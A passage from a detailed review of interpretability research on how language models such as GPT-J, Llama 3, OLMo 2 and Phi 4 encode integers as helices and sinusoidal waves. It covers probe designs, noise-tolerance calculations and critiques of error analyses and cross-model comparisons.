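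The probes also worked, though less accurately, on numbers written as words, which they had not been trained on. For "zero" to "fifty", they were right 68.6% of the time at the best layer.

### A line and four circles

A helix, the shape of a screw's thread, combines a line with a circle, so a point moving along it circles repeatedly while moving steadily forward. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposed that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent numbers as a generalized helix, which has several circles and one line.

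The researchers had found both a linear trend and repeating waves in GPT-J's hidden states after the first layer. For the numbers from 0 to 99, position along the direction of greatest variance changed almost linearly with the number. A Fourier transform over 0 to 359 gave peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The peak at 2 disappeared when they added 360, because a Fourier transform over an odd count, here 361, has no component with a period of exactly 2. The method can therefore miss a wave that is there, which the researchers list as a limitation. They also included a period of 100, partly because it was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

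The formula for the hidden state of a number a is

**h**(a) = **C** · **B**(a),

**B**(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)].

**B**(a) contains the number itself and a point on each of the four circles. The researchers fitted the coefficient matrix **C** by linear regression after reducing the hidden states to 100 dimensions. The formula has nine terms, but only eight contribute because sin(2πa/2) is zero for every integer a.

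Kantamneni and Tegmark judged the formula's fit by testing whether GPT-J could use it. They ran the model on a prompt with the wrong first number, replaced the hidden state at that number with the formula's approximation of the hidden state for the right number, and measured how much the correct answer's score rose. They repeated the test with the actual hidden state for the right number and with three other approximations: the circles without the line, the first nine principal components, and a polynomial with nine terms. The table shows the rise at the best layer for each.

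| Task | Actual hidden state | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

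For addition, the helix restores 86% of the effect of the actual hidden state, and the circles alone restore 82%. The polynomial, which can only describe a smooth curve, restores 37%. The helix does worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and the equation, so GPT-J's hidden states contain something the helix leaves out that is useful for those tasks.

Two controls make overfitting unlikely. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest, it still beat the principal components. When they fitted it to the numbers in random order, it had no effect. The fit improved sharply between the input embeddings and the hidden states after the first layer, so these results are weaker evidence about the embeddings themselves.

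### Why waves can identify an exact integer

Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that circles protect the model from noise. To test how well GPT-J could add with a line instead, they fitted one to its representations of 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997. They then added positions on the line and counted a sum as correct if the result was closer to the right answer's position than to any other number's. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

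An R² of 0.997 on this range leaves a typical error of about 1.6. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, adding two such positions raises the typical error to about 2.2, and rounding the sum gives the right integer about 18% of the time, which is close to the reported result.

A calculation with ideal circles shows how waves avoid this problem. It is an illustration, worked out here from the geometry alone, and doesn't measure any actual model. Suppose that every point in an encoding has to stay within a distance R of the centre. A line can then be at most 2R long, and 1,000 integers spread evenly along it are 0.002R apart. A circle of period 10 has only ten positions, and neighbouring ones are

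2R · sin(π/10) = 0.618R

apart, about 309 times as far. The circle identifies only the last digit, however. A circle of period 1,000 would distinguish all the integers, but its neighbours would be only 0.006R apart.

The solution is to read several circles in order. Suppose the number is 347, the circles have periods 10, 100 and 1,000, and noise has turned each pointer 10° too far. The first circle gives the last digit, 7. On the second circle, only the ten numbers out of a hundred that end in 7 are still possible. The third circle also has ten candidates, the numbers that end in 47.

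| Period | Correct angle | Angle with noise | Value at that angle | Possible values | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 252.0° | 262.0° | 7.3 | 0, 1, 2, … 9 | 7 |
| 100 | 169.2° | 179.2° | 49.8 | 7, 17, 27, … 97 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 124.9° | 134.9° | 374.8 | 47, 147, 247, … 947 | 347 |

The third pointer is off by almost 28 integers, but the result is still exactly 347. At each step the ten candidates are 36° apart, so the decoder picks the right one as long as the error is below 18°. An 18° error equals half an integer on the first circle, five integers on the second and fifty on the third. A point can move by up to 0.309R in any direction and still be closest to the right candidate, compared with 0.001R on the line.

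Three circles of radius R take up more room than one line, but they still have a much larger tolerance when the whole encoding must stay within R. Each circle then shrinks to a radius of 0.577R and the tolerance to 0.178R, about 178 times that of the line. The main drawback is that the circles need six dimensions instead of one, but a language model has thousands.

If the noise exceeds the limit on one circle, the decoder gets one digit wrong. An error of 20° on only the first circle gives 348. The same error on only the second gives 357, and on only the third, 447. These mistakes resemble the ones that Levy and Geva found, although theirs occurred in sums, where later steps can also go wrong. Levy and Geva similarly argue that noise of 1% can turn 120 into 121 if the model stores the value as a single quantity, but is too small to change any digit if the model stores each one separately.

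The waves of periods 2 and 5 help protect the last digit against noise, although a circle of period 10 already determines it. If waves of periods 10, 5 and 2 contribute equally to a total radius R, the two closest digits are 1.29R apart, more than twice as far as on a single circle of period 10 and radius R. This extra distance may be useful in a real model, where the circles differ in size. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that circles with shorter periods tended to be smaller, which leaves less distance between different last digits.

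Waves keep the numbers apart and also preserve the relations between them. Precision alone doesn't require waves, since random vectors with a thousand entries would keep 1,000 integers even further apart, at about 1.41R. But random vectors would have no common pattern, so the model would have to learn each sum separately.

Engineers can build such an encoding by hand, such as FoNE. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) describes how FoNE represents any number by sines and cosines with periods based on powers of ten. The vector has the same length for every number, whereas in xVal, the method of Golkar and colleagues, the length grows with the value.

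### One structure or three

The three accounts overlap, although Zhu and colleagues describe a line, Levy and Geva a circle for each digit, and Kantamneni and Tegmark a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits are themselves a generalized helix, with periods 10, 100 and so on. *Close enough? (2026)*, a study of multiplication errors, also presents the helix as consistent with the waves described by Zhou and colleagues.

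For the last digit, the digit circle and the wave of period 10 are identical, but the circle for the tens digit differs slightly from a wave of period 100. The digit pointer stays at 4 from 40 to 49 and then jumps to 5, while the wave moves a little with every integer. The wave still accounts for 97% of the variance in the pointer's position, so a probe trained to find one would do fairly well if the model contained the other.

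One experiment supports the smooth version. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the circle of period 100 in GPT-J without the numbers ending in 3, then checked where those numbers fell. Each fell roughly where a continuous curve would put it, with 93 between 89 and 95. If the position depended only on the tens digit, 93 would have fallen at the same point as 95. The test covered only two-digit numbers in one model.

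It is harder to say whether the encoding also has a separate linear part. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proves, for an idealized model, that a linear probe can recover a coordinate such as a year from slow waves alone. The probe adds up the waves, leaving out only the fastest, to approximate a straight line. For the integers from 0 to 999, the ten slowest waves, with periods from 1,000 down to 100, would give an R² of about 0.94 even if the encoding had no linear part.

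The helix's advantage over the circles, 7.21 against 6.83, is some evidence for a line in GPT-J. But the experiment used only numbers up to 99, and a wave with a period of 1,000 is almost straight over that range, so the line could be part of a larger circle. The researchers also note that the fitted line overlapped with the sine wave of period 100, although the components were otherwise mostly independent.

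The slow waves also explain why different methods gave different pictures. Where the slow waves are strongest, the first principal components mostly show them, and the numbers appear along a line or an open loop. Researchers looking for the main direction leave out the later components, which contain the fast waves that determine the last digit.

Cacioli nevertheless regards digit structure as real but secondary. In his data, a number's logarithm explains 55% to 63% of the variance in the distances between hidden states, and its digit count explains 8% to 15%. But 347 and 348 have the same digit count, so this comparison doesn't test the digit circles.

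Later measurements fit the view that the three accounts describe parts of one structure. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to read the sum at the end of an addition prompt, for every period from 1 to 150. The probes reliably recovered periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The last three are ten times the first three, so they describe the tens digit the way 2, 5 and 10 describe the units digit.

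None of the three shapes predicts a break at 100, but in GPT-J the values along the main direction jump there, and Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that three-digit numbers occupy a different space. Levy and Geva saw something similar in an early layer of Llama 3 8B, where 0 to 99 formed one half-circle and the larger numbers another. A helix fitted to two-digit numbers may therefore not fit three-digit numbers such as 347. Levy and Geva's probes decoded three-digit numbers, but from hidden states after several layers, so the result doesn't show how precisely the input embeddings alone identify an integer.

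## June 2025: exact integers recovered from input embeddings

Kadlčík and colleagues tested the input embeddings in isolation. They released their paper in June 2025 and published it that November in the proceedings of EMNLP, a language technology conference. They suspected that the embeddings were much more precise than earlier probes suggested, and that those probes had recovered numbers poorly because they were designed to detect the wrong pattern.

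The study covers open models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 (Microsoft) and OLMo 2 (Allen Institute for AI) families, ranging from 1 billion (1B) to 72 billion parameters. Each model has a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999, and therefore 1,000 number embeddings.

### Naming an integer that was not in the training data

Because each model has only one embedding for 347, a probe tested on 347 has seen neither the vector nor the answer in training.

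Kadlčík and colleagues compared four probes that can give the right answer even for integers that did not occur in training. Two calculate a number. The other two choose from a list of all the integers, using a rule fixed in advance that gives each integer its own code.

| Probe | Formula | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | **a** · **x** + b | the result, rounded |
| Logarithmic | exp(**a** · **x** + b) − 1 | the result, rounded |
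| Binary | (**W**ₒᵤₜ **B**)ᵀ (**W**ᵢₙ **x**) | the integer with the highest score |
| Sinusoidal | (**W**ₒᵤₜ **S**)ᵀ (**W**ᵢₙ **x**) | the integer with the highest score |

Here **x** is the embedding. The logarithmic probe works like the one Zhu and colleagues used, but it predicts the logarithm of n + 1 because 0 has no logarithm.

In the other two formulas, **B** and **S** are fixed tables with one code for each integer. **B** contains the integers in binary, so the code for 347 is 0101011011. **S** contains the values of many sine and cosine waves at each integer. The probe learns only the two matrices called **W**. **W**ᵢₙ reduces the embedding to 100 numbers, which determines which parts of the embedding the probe uses. **W**ₒᵤₜ converts each integer's code to 100 numbers, which determines which waves count and how much. To score an integer, the probe multiplies the two lists entry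 by entry and adds up the results.

Neither matrix has weights reserved for a particular integer. The training numbers determine how waves correspond to directions in the embedding, and the table already contains the code for 347.

An idealized case shows why the scores single out the right integer. Suppose that the embedding of n contains a point on a circle, (cos wn, sin wn), and that **W**ᵢₙ extracts it. If **W**ₒᵤₜ picks the same wave from the code of a candidate m, their product is

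cos wn · cos wm + sin wn · sin wm = cos w(n − m),

which is 1 when m equals n. With circles of periods 10, 100 and 1,000, the embedding of 347 gives the candidate 347 a score of 3. The closest rivals, such as 348, 357 and 447, score 2.81. The result is the same whether or not 347 was among the training numbers.

Kadlčík and colleagues describe **S** as a Fourier basis, a set of waves that can be added together to build other patterns. For the integer i, they give its entries as sin(i · eʲ · 1000/d) for even j and cos(i · eʲ⁺¹ · 1000/d) for odd j, where d is the number of entries in the embedding. The formula probably contains a misprint, because as written the frequency grows so fast that within a few dozen entries a computer could no longer evaluate the waves accurately.

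The binary probe is a useful comparison because its codes also identify every integer exactly. It identifies an integer correctly if, for each of the ten binary digits, a weighted sum of the embedding's entries is positive when the digit is 1 and negative when it is 0. The last binary digit is 0 for even integers and 1 for odd ones, which corresponds to a wave of period 2. The other digits repeat every 4, 8, 16 integers and so on, whereas the spikes that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL follow the decimal system.

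### The test and its results

Kadlčík and colleagues split the integers into 20 parts of 50, so that each integer was in the test set exactly once. They used a separate group of integers to decide when to stop training the binary and sinusoidal probes.

During training, these two probes chose only among the training integers. If the held-out integers had also been options, they would never have been the right answer, and the probes would have learned not to choose them. In the test, the probes chose among all 1,000 integers, so a random guess would be right one time in 1,000.

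The probes scored 0 on both controls, random vectors and shuffled embeddings, because no rule connects those vectors with the numbers. When a probe trained on other integers recovers an integer from its real embedding, the embeddings must follow a rule precise enough to distinguish that integer from its neighbours.

Kadlčík and colleagues report "near-perfect accuracy" for the sinusoidal probe across a range of models, and it consistently did better than the other three probes. In Llama 3 1B, they list only four tokens that it decoded incorrectly (0, 4, 977 and 999), which corresponds to an accuracy of 99.6%. Two of these, 0 and 999, are at the ends of the range and have only one neighbour each, which may make them harder to decode.

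Part of the difference in accuracy between the sinusoidal probe and the linear and logarithmic probes could come from how they were trained. Kadlčík and colleagues fitted the linear and logarithmic probes by least squares, but trained the sinusoidal and binary probes step by step, with a penalty on large weights. The binary probe is the better comparison because it differs from the sinusoidal probe only in its table of codes. Its lower accuracy suggests that the sinusoidal probe is more accurate partly because its codes are waves.

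The waves are also visible in the embeddings without a probe. In most of the models, the principal components rise and fall regularly when the numbers are in order, and a Fourier transform shows that their strength is concentrated in a few frequencies. The probe alone isn't enough evidence of waves, because **W**ₒᵤₜ can mix the waves in **S** into other shapes. Štefánik and colleagues, who include the whole team behind the earlier paper, later noted that the original probe doesn't enforce a strict wave structure, and built one with learned frequencies that does.

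### A line or a linear probe

Kadlčík and colleagues write that their result contradicts Zhu and colleagues' finding that language models encode numbers linearly. Whether it does depends on what "linearly" means. Like Levy and Geva's digit probes, the sinusoidal probe is linear in the vector it reads, but it doesn't assume that the value, or its logarithm, increases along a single direction.

The newer study shows that a regression probe can miss an exact encoding, which removes the main reason for treating low probe accuracy as a sign of imprecision. It doesn't prove that the hidden states Zhu and colleagues probed contained exact values, because it examined different models and tested input embeddings instead of hidden states.

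### Accurate sums without clear waves

The sinusoidal probe had low accuracy on OLMo 2 32B. The principal components of this model's number embeddings show little regularity, and their strength is spread over many more frequencies than in the other models.

OLMo 2 32B is nevertheless very good at arithmetic. Kadlčík and colleagues asked eight models to add pairs of integers from 1 to 499 and to subtract a smaller integer from a larger one, both between 1 and 999. The prompts contained no worked examples. They tried a few wordings, such as "The result of x₁ plus x₂ is", on the 1B models and kept the one that worked best.

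OLMo 2 32B made errors on 0.05% of the additions, or roughly 125 of the 249,001 possible pairs. Only Phi 4 did better. In subtraction, OLMo 2 32B's error rate was 0.37%, about the same as that of the much smaller OLMo 2 7B.

The token's embedding is the model's only information about which number it received. If the model adds almost every pair correctly, its embeddings must identify the numbers, so missing information can't explain the probe's failure. The embeddings may follow a rule other than the waves in **S**. Or they may have no common rule, and the model may have learned to recognize each of the thousand tokens individually. Its first layers could then convert the tokens into a more regular form. This is plausible because Kantamneni and Tegmark had found that their helix fitted hidden states after the first layer much better than it fitted input embeddings, but an experiment on embeddings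 alone can't confirm it.

A model can therefore add accurately without regular waves in its input embeddings, though it may still need waves in its later layers, where the addition takes place. Kadlčík and colleagues say this exception raises doubts about how widely Zhou and colleagues' conclusions apply. They also list the exception as a limitation of their own method, which works only when researchers already know what structure to look for.

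The sinusoidal probe recovers numbers from the embeddings of OLMo 2 1B much more successfully than from those of OLMo 2 32B, yet the 1B model gets more than a fifth of the additions wrong. Across these two models, the probe's accuracy does not predict how well a model adds.

### Whether imprecise embeddings explain the errors

Kadlčík and colleagues claim in their abstract that the precision of the embeddings, as measured by the probe, "explains a large portion" of errors in elementary arithmetic. The claim appears in the revised version and the published paper. In their conclusion, they say only that this precision can explain "a proportion" of the errors.

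To test the connection, they checked whether the sinusoidal probe had misread either of the two numbers in the problem for each wrong answer. The last two columns of the table give the share of wrong answers for which the probe had misread at least one number.

| Model | Addition errors | Subtraction errors | Addition errors with a misread number | Subtraction errors with a misread number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
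| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 28.08% | 39.12% | 9.06% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 0.36% | 21.34% | 29.51% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 0.17% | 41.22% | 26.83% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.05% | 0.37% | not reported | not reported |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 1.42% | 4.61% | 0.39% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 0.15% | 1.24% | 1.04% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 0.01% | 8.01% | 0.00% |
| Phi 4 15B | 0.00% | 0.00% | not reported | not reported |

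Even where the share is highest, most errors involve two numbers that the probe read correctly. In the Llama models the share never exceeds about 8%, so imprecise embeddings can't be the main cause of errors there.

Some misread numbers would also turn up among the errors by chance. If the probe misreads a share m of the numbers, about

1 − (1 − m)²

of all pairs contain at least one misread number. For m = 5%, this is almost 10% of pairs. A model whose errors had nothing to do with its embeddings would then still show a misread number in almost 10% of them. Kadlčík and colleagues don't compare their figures with this baseline.

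The comparison is possible for Llama 3 1B because they name the four misread tokens, 0, 4, 977 and 999, in a later experiment on the same model with the same kind of probe. The calculation below assumes that the same tokens are misread here and that the tests covered every possible pair. Only 4 can occur as an input in the additions, since 0 is excluded and 977 and 999 are too large. The subtractions can contain 4, 977 and 999.

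| Llama 3 1B | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Misread numbers that can occur | 4 | 4, 977, 999 |
| Share of all pairs that contain one | 0.40% | 0.60% |
| Share of errors that contain one | 4.61% | 0.39% |
| Error rate for pairs that contain one | about 30% | about 0.9% |
| Error rate for all pairs | 2.58% | 1.42% |

The addition results support the claim that misread numbers cause errors, although on a small scale. Sums that contain a 4 are wrong more than ten times as often as the average sum. But subtraction problems with a misread number are answered correctly slightly more often than average.

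The embedding alone can't easily explain this difference, because the token 4 has the same embedding in both tasks. Even if all the subtraction errors in the table involved 4, the model would get only about 3% of the subtractions with a 4 wrong. The errors with 4 therefore seem to depend on the task. Perhaps Llama 3 1B has difficulty with single-digit numbers in this kind of addition prompt. The error rates for 3 and 5, which the probe decodes correctly, would show whether 4 is unusual.

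The OLMo models support the claim more strongly. For chance alone to explain the 41% in OLMo 2 13B, the probe would have to misread about 23% of the numbers in the additions, which would not fit the very high accuracy that Kadlčík and colleagues describe for almost all the models. Errors and misread numbers therefore probably occur together in this model more often than chance would predict.

The figures for OLMo 2 1B also imply an upper limit on the probe's accuracy. The model got 22.21% of its additions wrong, and the probe misread a number in 39.12% of those, which is 8.7% of all additions. If the probe had misread only 22 of the 499 numbers, 8.6% of the pairs would contain a misread number, so it must have misread at least 23. Its accuracy on these numbers is therefore about 95% or lower. The true count is probably higher than 23, because with exactly 23 the model would have to get nearly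 every sum containing a misread number wrong.

This association doesn't prove that the embedding caused the error. A number that is rare in the training text may have a less regular embedding, and the model will also have trained on fewer sums that include it. Irregular embeddings and addition errors could then occur together even if neither caused the other.

Models can also use numbers that the probe misreads. Of the sums that include a misread number, OLMo 2 13B got about 216 wrong. Even if the probe misread only one number, that number would appear in 997 sums, so the model must have answered at least 78% of these sums correctly. The same calculation gives at least 95% for Llama 3 8B. An embedding that departs from the general pattern can therefore still be good enough for addition.

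Kadlčík and colleagues also compared right and wrong answers in the two smallest models, OLMo 2 1B and Llama 3 1B. The models tended to give their chosen answer a lower probability when it was wrong. The same attention heads, the separate units within a layer's attention part, were active in both cases, though the pattern was noisier in failed additions. The researchers see this as a difference "in degree rather than kind". Most of the activity in Llama 3 1B was in its later layers, even though the embeddings already contain precise information about the numbers, and the researchers suggest that this delay in processing may explain some of the errors.

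### Repairing four embeddings

To test more directly for a causal effect, Kadlčík and colleagues changed the embeddings of the four misread tokens in Llama 3 1B (0, 4, 977 and 999) and checked whether the errors decreased. They kept the trained sinusoidal probe fixed and adjusted the four embeddings in small steps until these fitted the pattern that the probe had found in the other numbers. They then gave the model additions and multiplications in which one of the four numbers was an input or the correct answer.

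| Problems with one of the four numbers | Errors before | Errors after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 17.6% | 13.0% | 26% |
| Multiplication | 8.5% | 7.7% | 9.4% |

This is better evidence than the shares of errors, because only the four embeddings changed. It suggests that their irregularity caused some of the mistakes. It also suggests that the model uses the pattern the probe detected, since the researchers adjusted the embeddings to fit the probe and did not train them on arithmetic.

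However, about three quarters of the addition errors and more than nine tenths of the multiplication errors remained after the repair. The addition error rate was still 13.0%, about five times the model's 2.58% on the general addition test. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the general test excluded 0 and inputs above 499. But if these four numbers had lacked only regular embeddings, the repair should have brought the error rate much closer to normal.

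Sums with a misread number account for 4.61% of the errors Llama 3 1B makes on the general addition test. If the repair removed 26% of those errors, the model's total addition errors would fall by only about 1.2%.

The experiment also lacks a control to help show whether the improvement came from restoring the wave pattern or just from changing the embeddings. Such a control could move the four embeddings by the same distance in random directions, or adjust four embeddings that the probe already read correctly.

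Kadlčík and colleagues call the scale of the experiment "anecdotal" and explain that the probe's low error rate left them few embeddings to repair. OLMo 2 1B would allow a larger test, because the probe misreads at least 23 of its embeddings and the model makes enough mistakes that even a modest improvement would be measurable.

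## October 2025 to April 2026: the same encoding across models, layers and ordinary text

Kadlčík and colleagues had recovered integers only from the input embeddings, but exact embeddings are of little use if later layers lose the number's exact value. In *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) followed the encoding through the rest of the network and into ordinary sentences. They released the paper in October 2025 and revised it in April 2026. ACL, a computational linguistics conference, published it in July 2026 as *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*.

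In the published abstract, Štefánik and colleagues call the representations "almost perfectly universal", meaning that different models encode numbers alike and that one model keeps the same encoding across its layers and different kinds of text. The evidence is stronger for some parts of this claim than for others.

### Comparing eight models

Štefánik and colleagues compared the input embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. For every pair of numbers in a model, they computed the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They then calculated the rank correlation between one model's list of similarities and another's. For 1,000 numbers, each list has 499,500 entries. They used similarities because embeddings from different models can't be compared entry by entry. The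 vectors have different numbers of entries, and the twelfth entry in one model has nothing to do with the twelfth entry in another.

An idealized embedding shows what such a list contains. If an embedding consists of three equal circles with periods 10, 100 and 1,000, the similarity of two numbers n and m is

[cos(2π(n − m)/10) + cos(2π(n − m)/100) + cos(2π(n − m)/1000)] / 3.

This gives 0.94 for 347 and 357 but only 0.32 for 347 and 352, even though 352 is closer to 347. Every model with these three circles would have the same list, regardless of which directions in its vectors held the circles. Two models can therefore match perfectly on this test even though a probe fitted to one would fail on the other.

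The baseline was 1,000 random word pieces that occur in every model's vocabulary. For every pair of models, both within and across families, the representations of numbers were more similar than those of the random pieces. Some models, especially in the Phi family, matched the others less well.

The comparison with the baseline shows that models agree more on numbers than on random word pieces, but not that waves are responsible. Numbers have an order that random word pieces lack, so models that stored only rough magnitude would also agree more on numbers. Token frequency could also contribute, because some numbers are much more common in text than others and embeddings may partly reflect how common a token is.

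### The 63 strongest frequencies

Štefánik and colleagues also compared the waves themselves. They applied PCA and then a Fourier transform to each model's number embeddings, and ranked the frequencies by strength. For each pair of models, they took the k strongest frequencies from each and divided the number of frequencies on both lists by the number on at least one. With k = 63, every pair scored exactly 1, which means all the models had the same 63 strongest frequencies.

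They chose 63 to separate the waves that carry information from the noise below them. For each value of k, they calculated the lowest score between any two models, then picked the largest k at which that score was still 1. This method guaranteed the perfect score, so the finding is that all eight models agree on a list as long as 63.

Chance can't explain this. A Fourier transform over 1,000 integers has about 500 frequencies, and two random lists of 63 would share about 8, giving a score of 0.07.

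The score doesn't show which frequencies are on the list. If strength fell as waves got faster, every model's list would consist of the 63 slowest waves, with periods from 1,000 down to about 16. The lists would then match perfectly without including any of the fast waves that determine the last digit. The score also ignores how strong each wave is. And a shared frequency is weaker evidence than a shared exact encoding, since Fu and colleagues found that models can have the same spikes without linearly separable residues.

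The random word pieces also favoured a few frequencies. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the sampling caused this, because a piece has to be common to appear in several vocabularies. For k above about 250, the models agreed more on the random pieces than on the numbers. At that point each list contained half of all the frequencies. A few frequencies hold most of the strength in the number embeddings, so the ranking of the rest may be largely noise.

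### A probe made only of waves

The original sinusoidal probe can mix the waves in its table into other shapes. In Llama 3.2 1B, the table has 2,048 waves for 1,000 integers, so a mixture can in principle take any value at each integer.

For the revised paper, the researchers built a probe that learns the waves directly. The value of a wave at the integer n is

A · sin(ωn + φ),

where ω is the frequency, φ the phase and A the amplitude. The period is 2π/ω. The phase shifts the wave sideways, and a shift of a quarter turn changes a sine into a cosine. The amplitude determines how much the wave counts. Training adjusts all three for each wave.

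The waves fitted to the training numbers still determine the code for an unseen number such as 347. Each wave must now be a true sine wave, but researchers no longer have to fix its frequency in advance. The fitted frequency is not always unique, because different waves, such as cosine waves with periods of 10 and 10/9, can have the same values at every integer.

### From the embeddings into the layers

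Štefánik and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B addition prompts of the form x₁ + x₂ and trained probes to recover x₂ from the hidden states at every layer. They tested the probes on values of x₂ that had not occurred in training, and the sinusoidal probe was more accurate than the others. The regression probes of earlier studies can therefore underestimate how precisely hidden states, as well as embeddings, encode numbers.

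An encoding found in addition prompts might not occur in more typical text. The researchers therefore collected passages from four areas in which numbers matter: recipes, dates in legal documents, medical diagnostic codes, and mathematical word problems. They replaced the original numbers with integers drawn evenly from those in the model's vocabulary. They then trained a separate probe for each layer of six models, holding out 100 integers for evaluation.

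Replacing the numbers with random ones produces strange text, such as a recipe that calls for 847 eggs, but it makes the test stricter. In real recipes, a probe could infer many oven temperatures from the words before them. Those words don't predict a random number, so the probe has to decode it from the model's encoding of the token itself.

Accuracy was above 70% for all but three combinations of model and layer, and above 90% for most. The great majority of results below 80% came from the first and last layers.

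If a probe scores low on the first layer and higher on a later one, the first layer's state at the number's position must already have contained the number. The number occurs only at that position in the passage, so later layers could not have brought it in from elsewhere. The higher score means that the encoding changed into a form that the probe can decode more easily.

This argument doesn't apply to the last layer, since no later layer can recover the number. The model uses the final hidden state at the token 847 to predict the next token, perhaps "eggs", and may no longer need the number by then.

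Štefánik and colleagues looked for differences in the form of the encoding by examining the weights the probes applied to the vectors. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probes relied on a few wave features in the intermediate layers, while the encoding at the input and output was spread over many more. The researchers suggest that training rewards a model for making tokens easy to tell apart at the output, which favours many features, but does not directly reward this in the intermediate layers. The contrast did not hold in OLMo 2 7B and Phi 4 15B, which used many features in their intermediate layers too. It was also unrelated to how well the models did arithmetic.

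### One probe for many layers

In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one layer also worked very well on nearby layers, except when either layer was the first or last. This suggests that nearby layers encode numbers in similar ways, since a probe would fail on a layer with a different encoding. Of all the models, OLMo 2 1B had the weakest transfer between layers.

The researchers then trained probes on all layers but one and tested them on the layer left out. Across the intermediate layers of three models, the probes identified numbers with 95% to 100% accuracy. The test is demanding because the probes were trained on neither the tested numbers nor the tested layer.

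Some transfer between neighbouring layers is expected, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and a number's encoding can pass through largely unchanged. To find the source of this consistency, Štefánik and colleagues also probed the separate components of the layers in Llama 3.2 1B. The attention output largely lacked the wave pattern, and the feedforward block restored much of it. They attribute the consistency mainly to the residual stream, which carries the encoding past both components. The shared encoding is therefore better described as preserved across layers than as recomputed in each one.

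Probes trained on ordinary passages were about as accurate on addition prompts, but probes trained on addition prompts lost accuracy on ordinary passages. In prompts that all have the form x₁ + x₂, the hidden states above x₂ have a lot in common, and a probe can learn to depend on details that are stable only there. Training on varied passages forces the probe to use features that stay the same when the context changes.

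This matters for most of the earlier work, which relied on short artificial prompts. A probe from such a study may fail on natural text even if the model encodes numbers there in the same way. Štefánik and colleagues therefore recommend training probes on natural text, and warn against drawing general conclusions from artificial prompts alone.

### Numbers longer than three digits

The models in this study split the number 347125806 into the tokens 347, 125 and 806, so no single input embedding represents the whole number. The researchers tested whether the last token's hidden state contains the earlier tokens by placing numbers of two to six tokens in BBC news articles published after the models' training data ended.

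The state above 806 begins as the embedding of 806, which contains no information about 125 or 347. Attention has to bring that information in from the earlier positions. The model also has to keep track of which piece came first, because adding the embeddings would give the same result for 125806 and 806125. It can do this by writing the earlier piece into different directions of the vector, where a separate probe can find it.

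In Llama 3.2 1B, a sinusoidal probe recovered the immediately preceding token, here 125, with 99% accuracy. The last state of a two-token number, such as 347125, therefore holds almost everything needed to reconstruct the number. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers with more than three tokens (a billion or more), and was close to zero for the fifth token before the last.

Recovering a number's value requires knowing the place value of each piece as well as its digits. In 347125806, the piece 125 stands for 125,000, but in 34712580, which the tokenizer splits into 347, 125 and 80, it stands for 12,500. The length of the last token determines which, because it sets how many digits follow 125. The experiment measured only whether the probes identified each piece, so it doesn't show whether the model combines them into one quantity.

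The earlier digits of a long number remain available to the model despite the collapse. Later tokens can use attention to retrieve the state above 347 from its own position. The collapse affects only the representation of the entire number in one vector, which a model that works on the number piece by piece may never need.

### Why TunedLens missed the numbers

Štefánik and colleagues repeated the test with TunedLens, a general-purpose tool for reading hidden states. For each layer, it learns a simple transformation from the hidden state to scores for all tokens, trained to match the model's final prediction. TunedLens was much worse than the sinusoidal probe at recovering earlier pieces of a number.

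TunedLens and the sinusoidal probe are trained on different tasks. If an article contains "347125806 pounds", TunedLens learns to output what the model will predict after the token 806, such as "pounds". Its training doesn't reward preserving 125, because the model is not about to write it. The sinusoidal probe is trained with 125 as the correct answer, so it learns to find it. TunedLens also relies on the model's output vectors, but the hidden layers of the Llama models encode numbers in a different form from the output. Its failure on numbers is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing from the hidden layers.

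The same difference weakens the paper's suggestion that models carry numbers forward more often and more accurately than ordinary words. The researchers also used TunedLens on words, choosing 1,000 fairly common tokens to match the 1,000 numbers. It recovered some earlier words, so models carry words forward too. But the high accuracy for numbers comes from a probe trained to recover them, while the lower accuracy for words comes from TunedLens, which is trained to predict the next token. A fair comparison would need a probe trained to recover the preceding word.

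### Weekdays, months and number words

The revised paper extends the test to other ordered series (weekdays, months and number words). These samples are so small that one error lowers the accuracy by 14 percentage points for the seven weekdays and by 8 for the twelve months. A probe that has to identify an unseen weekday has only six others to learn from, while even a single wave has three adjustable values. Good results on such series are at most a hint that the encoding of integers extends to them.

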